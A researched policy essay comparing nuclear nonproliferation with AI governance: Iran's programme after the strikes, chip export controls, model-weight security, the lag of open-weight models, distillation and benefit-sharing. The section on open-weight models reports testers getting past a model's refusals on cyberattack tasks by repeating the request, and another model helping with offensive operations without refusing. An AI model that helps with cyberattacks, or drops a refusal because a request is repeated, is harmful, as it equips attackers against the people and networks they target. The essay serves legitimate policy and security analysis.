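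The same opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his top military and intelligence officials. If Hymans is right that management limits most projects, their deaths could delay a bomb more than the loss of any physicist. The attacks might also have removed leaders who had decided against building one.

### Can anyone bomb knowledge?

Attacks can destroy some tacit knowledge, because it can die with its owner. Opponents of the attacks often say that nobody can bomb knowledge, which is truer of explicit knowledge. Iran has trained people for decades, and Russia alone had trained hundreds by 2003, so killing twenty people cannot have removed most of what the country knows about enrichment. Knowledge held by a small group of weapons specialists is more vulnerable.

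In March 2026, reporters asked Grossi whether force could settle the matter, and he said he did not think so. He described a vast programme with expertise and infrastructure built up over decades. After the war, he said, "the material will still be there, the enrichment capacities will be there", and governments would have to negotiate again.

President Trump has maintained since 2025 that the strikes "obliterated" Iran's programme. Netanyahu, who ordered the Israeli strikes, made a narrower claim in April 2026. He said that Iran no longer had a working enrichment plant but still had enriched uranium, which would have to leave the country by agreement or by other means. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also wants the uranium removed from Iran or diluted. Both men therefore agree that the attacks left the main danger in place, though they disagree about what to do next.

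### How long would rebuilding take?

Grossi told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026 that since June 2025 the agency had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). A satellite image from 30 January 2026, published with Murphy's October article for Reuters, shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. The roof could be there to hide salvage work or protect the ruin from the weather, so it does not prove that Iran was rebuilding the plant.

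The lack of visible repairs is weak evidence about how quickly Iran could rebuild. Its engineers may lack parts or money, or its leaders may see no point in repairing buildings that Israel can bomb again. The engineers could also be working somewhere else. On 25 November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of an underground site at Behjatabad, about midway between Isfahan and a fortified mountain near Natanz. Work began there in December 2025 and has gone unusually fast. The institute says the site's purpose is unclear but that a nuclear one "cannot be ruled out" (The Times of Israel, *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility*, 2026). It could equally be a missile base.

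The October explainer in The Straits Times calls the time Iran would need to restart enrichment "an open question". It depends on what Iran wants to rebuild. Replacing its old industrial capacity could take years, particularly if the attacks destroyed the factories that made centrifuges. Building a small plant to enrich the 60% stock further would take far less time. Iraq's inexperienced centrifuge group, with German help, needed about three years to test a machine with uranium gas. Iran has decades of practice, and its engineers have already solved problems like the contaminated parts that once wrecked their machines. If it also has centrifuges in storage, the delay could be short.

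Iran's engineers may still lose their skills if they have nothing to practise on, just as Iraq's ability to restart its programme faded after 1991. But in Iraq, inspectors had also removed the weapon-usable material and destroyed equipment. Iran has kept its uranium, and no inspector has supervised what happened to the rest of its programme.

### Waiting for inspectors

In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iranian mistrust has grown since the United States offered a reward of $20 million, and possible relocation, to people who provide information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested it might tempt inspectors to spy. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, promised to protect confidential information.

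The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board on 19 November that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). A week later Trump said that any new American attack would hit the fortified mountain near Natanz (Interfax, *Иран строит новый подземный объект вблизи своих ядерных комплексов*, 2026). The threat gives Iran a reason to keep the location of its remaining uranium secret even if it has no plan to build a bomb.

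The killings and the bombing may have delayed an Iranian bomb by several years, or Iran may not have been trying to build one. The attacks may also have increased political support in Iran for a bomb, as support for Iraq's enrichment programme grew after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Nobody outside Iran can yet tell which of these happened. Inspectors would first need to check the containers at Isfahan. If the IAEA's seals are intact, Iran has left its shortest route to a bomb unused through two military campaigns, which would suggest that its leaders had not ordered one. If containers are missing, inspectors will have to search for enough uranium for several bombs in a country whose centrifuges they stopped counting in 2021.

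## Is computing power to AI what fissile material is to the bomb?

Before June 2025 the IAEA could account for almost all of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, because inspectors could weigh it and seal the containers. People who want governments to control advanced AI have looked for something inspectors could count in the same way, and many have chosen compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. In practice this means controlling the specialised chips that supply it.

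Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. During training, large numbers of chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the data, the algorithms or the finished weights can copy them at almost no cost and keep the original, whereas a company that hands over its chips no longer has them.

### The case for controlling chips

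The fullest statement of the argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, who credit a 2018 paper by T. Hwang as one of the first to make the point. They think compute is the easiest input to AI for a government to regulate, for four reasons:

- It is detectable. Training and running AI on a large scale often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power.
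- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas it is much harder to keep people from using data, algorithms or a trained model.
- It is quantifiable. Governments can measure, report and verify how much computing power someone has.
- Its supply is concentrated. A small number of firms dominate several steps in making the chips, and some steps depend on a single company.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a set of governments that coordinate their nuclear export rules. Each dual-use good it controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so on this measure its task is harder than controlling chips.

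Sastry and colleagues compare making chips and training a model to mining and enriching uranium. Both are long, expensive processes that outsiders might be able to monitor. They suggest that governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre as they track uranium, using serial numbers, tamper-proofing, inspections and satellite images. They call the comparison imperfect but encouraging, because governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades.

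In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call uranium the "linchpin of atomic power" and write that AI chips now have a similar strategic weight. They want governments to know where the most advanced chips are and to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. They do not expect chip controls to restrain the great powers, so they rely on those powers threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. The attacks on Iran suggest that sabotage can come too late, since Iran had already accumulated its HEU. Likewise, bombing a data centre after training would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

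Other proposals would limit training itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of supply controls, licences and hardware changes that would stop training runs above a critical size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

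### Where the likeness holds

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | It comes only from enrichment plants and reactors. | Few firms can make advanced chips, but they sell them in very large numbers. |
| Detectability | It is radioactive and leaves traces. | Chips give off no radiation, though a large data centre is hard to hide. |
| Civilian use | HEU has few uses, and low-enriched uranium mostly fuels reactors. | Chips can run models for almost any business. |
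| Reuse | Each bomb needs its own material. | The same chips can train one model after another. |
| Fixed minimum | Physics sets a minimum for a bomb. | Nobody knows of a fixed minimum for a given capability. |

Chips resemble fissile material most closely in how hard they are to make. They are less alike in how they can be detected. Sastry and colleagues point out that much of what nuclear inspectors do depends on measuring radioactivity, whereas customs officers cannot find chips at a border by their radiation. A big data centre, like the huge enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, is easier to find than a centrifuge plant, but a crate of chips being shipped to one is no easier to find.

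*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which also compares chips with uranium, argues that chips are far more manageable because manufacturers can build security into them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding geolocation so that a chip could report where it is, which HEU in a tunnel at Isfahan cannot do. But such features would have to be in the chips before anyone smuggled them, and they would have to withstand an owner's attempts to remove them.

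Civilian use causes more trouble. An inspector who finds weapon-grade uranium in a state that has declared none has good reason to be alarmed, but a hall full of AI chips could be serving online shoppers or training a military model. The draft treaty would therefore have monitors first determine whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Sastry and colleagues thought current techniques for checking what another country's chips were doing were probably too intrusive for governments to accept. Similar difficulties led the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants to reject inspection in 1946.

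Training does not use up chips, so limiting them does not cap the number of AI models in the same way that limiting fissile material caps the number of bombs. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. In that comparison, the trained model corresponds to the HEU, but it is much harder to control because its owner can copy it.

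### The compute needed keeps falling

Skilled designers can make a bomb with less fissile material than beginners would need, but no design works below a certain amount. AI has no known floor of this kind. Developers keep finding algorithms that get the same result from less computing, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year:

compute needed later = compute needed today ÷ (yearly improvement)^years

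Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after two years it would take:

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would take:

10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

The same formula gives the time until the capability comes within the limits of the draft treaty:

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time until it falls to 10^24, the limit for a ban | Time until it falls to 10^22, the limit for monitoring |
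|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

Estimates of the real rate are uncertain because researchers have to compare an old model with an equally capable new one, and tests measure capability only roughly. A method that reduces the computing power small models need may also do less for large ones. The improvement may not continue at the same pace for eight years, so the later dates in the table are much less reliable than the two-year figures.

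Even so, a limit fixed at 10^24 operations would permit more capable models every year. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into AI algorithms. That would mean policing knowledge, and controls on physical objects were supposed to make that unnecessary. Congress took a similar step in 1946, when it created the category of restricted data.

Better chips add to the problem because, although a training run still needs the same number of operations, fewer chips can do them in the same time. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to erode many compute controls over time. They conclude that such controls may affect when a capability becomes widely available, and to whom, but not whether it does. On this view, a government should use the delay to prepare defences. They also warn that some specialised models could be dangerous without needing much compute.

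### Why large clusters still matter

People who favour compute controls can reply that efficiency gains help the richest developers too. If a new algorithm lets a small company train last year's best model, it also lets a large company train something better with the chips it already has. The most capable models would therefore still need very large clusters. Sastry and colleagues calculated that if the past decade's trends continued, training one leading system would cost about 2.2% of American GDP in 2032, roughly the Apollo programme's annual cost. They doubted that anyone would spend that much unless the returns were immense.

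Using a model also takes compute. Running it once needs far less than training it, but serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies as automated workers, needs many chips. Saif Khan, a former technology official in the Biden White House, said in January 2026 that a typical leading American AI company owned computing power equal to about two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. A country that obtained a good model but had few chips could not serve that many people or run that many copies.

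This reply is convincing about competition between large states, where what matters is who is ahead, but less so about terrorists. If an AI model is capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, it remains so after the leading developers have moved far beyond it. Compute controls can therefore preserve a lead for longer than they can keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach. Controls on fissile material can do both, because a state that cannot get the material has no nuclear weapons at all.

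### American controls on chips for China

The United States has applied the argument mainly to China. In 2022 it banned the sale of most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, and it has changed the policy several times since. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that under a rule of January 2026, officials review licence applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. Chinese customers could receive at most half as many of these chips as American customers bought, and could not use them for military purposes.

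Khan estimated that this would allow about two million chips into China. But in July 2026 the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Chinese companies could also rent time on American chips in other countries. The chips never entered China, so the export ban did not apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. Data centres anywhere now need a licence to provide a "significant volume" of computing power from advanced American chips to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. Exporters also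 need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter meets reporting requirements. There is an exception for systems that recommend products or posts, so officials now have to consider what the chips are used for as well as where they are.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The threshold does some of the work of the IAEA's significant quantity, since both tell officials how much is too much. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For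 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second

A company that rented just under this amount and ran the chips at full speed would need a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations. If efficiency improved threefold a year, two years from now it could train an equally capable model in less than six months. With sixfold yearly improvement, it would need about six weeks. Real training takes longer because chips rarely reach their rated speed, but a fixed threshold still becomes looser as efficiency improves.

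The rule's legal basis may also be open to challenge. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

### What the controls have achieved

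The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips rented abroad supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, puts the rented share at a fifth and thinks it could have reached a third the following year. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the 22% is less certain. If the estimates are roughly right, the earlier controls failed to block almost half of China's supply, though they made it harder to get. Chinese companies' willingness to go to this trouble also suggests that computing power does limit them.

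The November rule seems to have had some effect within weeks. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed a model due in November, perhaps until 2027. It also cites a report that Zhipu's rival Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million lease on data centre capacity in Indonesia. Some chip distributors reportedly refuse to supply anyone who rents computing power to Chinese companies, even below the threshold. These are early press reports, and a developer may have other reasons for delaying a model.

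Enforcement of the rule will probably matter more than its wording. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* quotes Miller calling the rule "a pretty big shift" if there is "at least half-hearted enforcement", but warns of a rush to smuggle the affected chips from Malaysia into China. Enforcement so far has been mixed. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the case was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. By comparison, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of HEU within a month.

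Nobody outside the companies that hold AI chips is counting most of them, though it may be possible to do so. Korea JoongAng Daily describes an investigation by CBS News and a research group which found that a Chinese-owned Nvidia partner had agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to what CBS called a small whisky importer in Taiwan. A national chip registry might have drawn attention to that customer. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track chips, but Congress has not yet required it.

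China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's more lasting response may be to make its own chips. Sastry and colleagues had warned that export controls give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without American parts. In January the Trump administration made a similar argument for selling H200s, saying that sales would discourage Chinese firms such as Huawei from catching up.

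Nuclear history offers some support for the worry that restricting chip sales will push China to make its own. Britain built its bomb without American help, and many countries developed their own centrifuges. Advanced chips are much harder to make than a basic centrifuge, so China may need far longer to replace the chips it can no longer buy, though it already has a company that makes AI chips.

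## Can AI capability spread through weights or know-how without large computing power?

Chip controls can slow a country that wants to train a leading AI model, but they do much less against one that gets hold of a model somebody else has trained. A country could download or steal the weights, train a cheaper model on a better one's answers, or hire people who know how the leading developers work.

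### What a thief of weights would hold

Libya could not have built a bomb from the warhead documents it bought without highly enriched uranium, a workshop and engineers. Someone who obtains an AI model's weights can run the model as received, without its training data or any understanding of why it works, but needs chips, software and someone who can run a server. In that respect weights are more like a finished bomb than a blueprint, except that the owner can copy them.

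The usual starting point on this subject is a study of weight security by the American research organisation RAND (2024), based partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It lists only two things a thief would still need. One is the compute to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a model handles, about 750 words in this case). OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reportedly spent $78 million on training its GPT-4 model:

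$78,000,000 ÷ $0.005 = 15.6 billion lots of a thousand tokens, or about 12 trillion words

A thief would have to generate that much text before running the model cost as much as training it had.

The chips must also have enough memory to hold the weights. A model with 750 billion weights fills about 750 gigabytes if each weight takes one byte. One of Nvidia's H200 chips holds 141 gigabytes, so six could hold the model, though they could serve only a small number of users. The American rule on remote access starts at about 330 chips of a more advanced type, so it would not cover the owner of six H200s.

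A thief also needs the model's architecture, its structure before training begins. RAND thinks this is harder to protect than the weights, because more people need to know it and it is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". A thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

### How well do developers guard their weights?

Large weight files are harder to steal unnoticed because they take longer to copy. Moving 750 gigabytes would take 100 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second, but a week at 10 megabits a second, which would give a security team time to notice. RAND recommended physical limits on connection speed as a longer-term measure. More urgently, it wanted developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. It thought most of its urgent measures were feasible within about a year, but no leading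 developer had fully adopted them. It judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that doing so might take five years. Meta had already lost control of the weights of one leading model in 2023, and the French company Mistral arguably lost control of another's in early 2024.

Developers have since promised more protection for model weights. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists weight security in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* among the elements common to the policies of 12 companies. Outsiders doubt that the companies' actual security has kept up with their promises. AI Lab Watch, a commentary site, notes that Google DeepMind recommends protection between the second and fourth of RAND's five security levels, but sees no reason to find the company's plans credible. *Closing the AI Security Gap*,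 another commentary site, puts the leading companies at about the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not governments. Neither site can inspect the companies, so these are informed guesses.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a breach reported in April 2026 at Anthropic, an American developer. A contractor's access let an unauthorised group use the company's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. The paper describes the group using the model, not copying its weights. The difference matters because a company can't recall copied weights the way it can close an account.

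Governments could require AI companies to secure their model weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They concluded that government-enforced standards would protect weights best but burden companies most, while self-regulation would leave security uneven.

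### Free copies, a few months late

Developers themselves published most of the weights in circulation. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so the lag between these models and the best closed ones is roughly how long a country must wait for free weights with a given capability.

Epoch AI, a research institute, measures the lag with an index that combines many tests. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in June 2026 that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and published its first comparison in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Another figure in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which reports a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

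| Test | Measured by | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Index of many tests, earlier estimate | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| Index of many tests, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Cyber tests, models of January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Short cyber tasks, 2026 | AISI | 4 to 5 months |
| Long simulated attacks, 2026 | AISI | Almost 7 months or more |

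The gap was thus growing on one measure and shrinking on another. Both can be true, since a developer can catch up in one skill while falling behind overall, but each finding rests on a handful of models. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. So far the best known open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has not matched them. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart found that K3 beat earlier open models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

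A model that is several months old can still do damage. Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. A long simulated attack on a corporate network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI (Zhipu), and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models in AISI's comparison. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot monitor their use or withdraw them.

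Someone still has to train the open model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, against 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out nearly six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference well inside the margin of error. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate "speculative", but if both estimates are right, Moonshot matched OpenAI with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute. Even that is more than most countries could assemble, so people who use open weights depend on a few companies that can still train these models and still choose to give them away.

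### Learning from another model's answers

Some of those companies may have had help from their rivals' models through distillation, in which a developer puts questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" on the replies. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from an expensive query and reuse it.

American developers have complained about distillation for almost two years. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt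 to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and tied part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

The companies know who used their services, but they are accusing competitors, and outsiders cannot check their records. Independent evidence shows that the practice is common. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which describe researchers using American models to produce training material and companies building software to automate the process. Distillation is not illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too. This evidence does not show how much distillation improved any particular model. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export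 controls* concedes that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's advanced abilities came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, explains why in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Developers first build a model's basic abilities in pretraining, which takes enormous compute, and then refine it for specific tasks in post-training. Distilled answers mainly help with post-training, so a developer can use them to improve a model it already has but needs its own chips to pretrain the next one. The student model may also miss whatever the teacher model was never asked or refused to answer, which could be one reason Kimi K3 did badly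 on the hardest cyber tasks.

The best evidence that distillation matters comes from attempts to stop it. A person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If that is true, training on American models' answers had been helping Z.AI. But in the same month Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times its size.

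### How much do developers learn from one another?

AI developers publish many of their methods and keep others secret. Some of the secrets are explicit and would fit in an email. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its technology. Other knowledge is more like a weapons designer's judgement, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running or why a training run has gone wrong.

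If this second kind were a serious barrier, rivals should have needed a long time to copy a method whose inventor had not explained it. They had a chance to show it with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model, and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, with open weights and a description of its method, in January 2025. Epoch AI's index shows how many others followed:

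- OpenAI's o3-mini scored 141.6 in January 2025.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February.
- DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 in May.
- Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.8 in July, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's larger o3, released in April.

Rivals took months to follow o1, while the Soviet Union took four years to build the bomb, even with a diagram of it. This was partly because o1 showed rivals it could be done, as Hiroshima had for the bomb. Software also gives quick feedback, since a programmer can change one line, run a small test and see the result the same day.

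However, every developer on that list already had experienced staff and a large supply of chips, and some may have distilled OpenAI's answers. The index also omits companies that tried and failed. The speed of copying therefore shows that tacit skill was a low barrier between strong developers, but it is weak evidence about a country with no AI industry, which might be in Libya's position.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that computing power is his own constraint. In leaked comments to investors, reported by Transformer, he said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model and Huawei could supply 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. DeepSeek's record makes his claim believable, although a shortage of chips is easier to admit to investors than a shortage of talent.

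Companies nonetheless pay a great deal to recruit people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, within a few points of the best model. Meta also had some of the world's largest data centres, so it is unclear how much of this result came from the recruits and how much from the chips.

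AI systems that do research could lower whatever skill barrier remains. OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" that could handle well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. If a model can do part of a researcher's job, anyone who holds its weights has a copy of the skill involved, including habits of judgement that nobody wrote down. No earlier technology let people copy tacit skill this way. But such a researcher runs on chips and needs more of them for its experiments. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to give its intern about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. Automation would therefore help a country that has chips but few experts much more than one that has neither.

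### Can AI advice replace practice at the bench?

Outside software, the question is whether a model can teach a person manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, which ran without their usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

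| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells came close and was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also tended to get further through each procedure before stopping. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely.

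The participants' accounts suggest why the gain was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a video can show what healthy cells look like. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got the details wrong on a DNA assembly task, and novices could not spot the errors.

The trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Most importantly for the argument about tacit knowledge, no group had a human teacher, so the trial did not measure how much personal instruction would have added. Researchers usually learn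 to grow cells from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices in the internet group managed it with search engines, videos and repeated attempts, which counts against a strong view of tacit skill.

### What could a benefit-sharing agreement offer?

Some proposals for international AI agreements would have the leaders share the technology's benefits with other countries, usually in return for accepting limits. The leaders could offer four things, which differ in how much the receiver could do alone and in whether the giver could take them back:

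| Offer | What the receiver could do alone | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Nothing once access ends, except use answers it has saved | Yes, at once |
| Weights | Run and adapt that model on its own chips, but not train a successor without far more compute | No, though it can withhold the next version |
| Chips | Run any open-weight model, and train its own if it has enough chips and skilled staff | Only if the chips have built-in controls, though it can stop supplying more |
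| Training of staff | Whatever its own chips and institutions allow | No, though it can stop teaching |

Hosted access is the easiest offer to control. The giver can see how people use the model and refuse dangerous requests, and the receiver needs no chips. But a government may not want its health service or tax office to depend on a connection that another government can cut. Rented computing power can be cut off in the same way. Moonshot trains its models largely on rented chips abroad. If it loses them all, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times.

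Weights offer the most independence for the least money, and a small country could run useful services on them for years. They are also the riskiest thing to share, since the receiver can strip out the safeguards and pass on copies. The risk is lower if an equally capable model is already public, so a country could share the weights of a model a few months behind the best with little added danger.

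The judgement on chips depends on how many are supplied. A few hundred would let a country run models for its own public services, and tens of thousands might let it train a competing model. Training staff looks harmless by comparison, but its result is the least certain. South Africa's trainees built a bomb after returning home, while many of Yugoslavia's emigrated. Nuclear assistance also seems to have worked best when the supplier sent specialists with the equipment, so chips and staff training would probably achieve more together than separately.

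In a technology race, the leading state can also share knowledge with a follower that agrees, in return, not to compete for a dangerous technology. The political scientists Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyse this exchange in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The title refers to the bargain in which states without nuclear weapons renounce them and get help with peaceful nuclear energy. Know-how is poorly suited to such a bargain because the leader cannot take it back if the follower breaks its promise, and in AI the same methods serve peaceful and dangerous uses. The leader keeps its influence only while it has something more to give, such as the next model, another year of hosted access or replacement chips.
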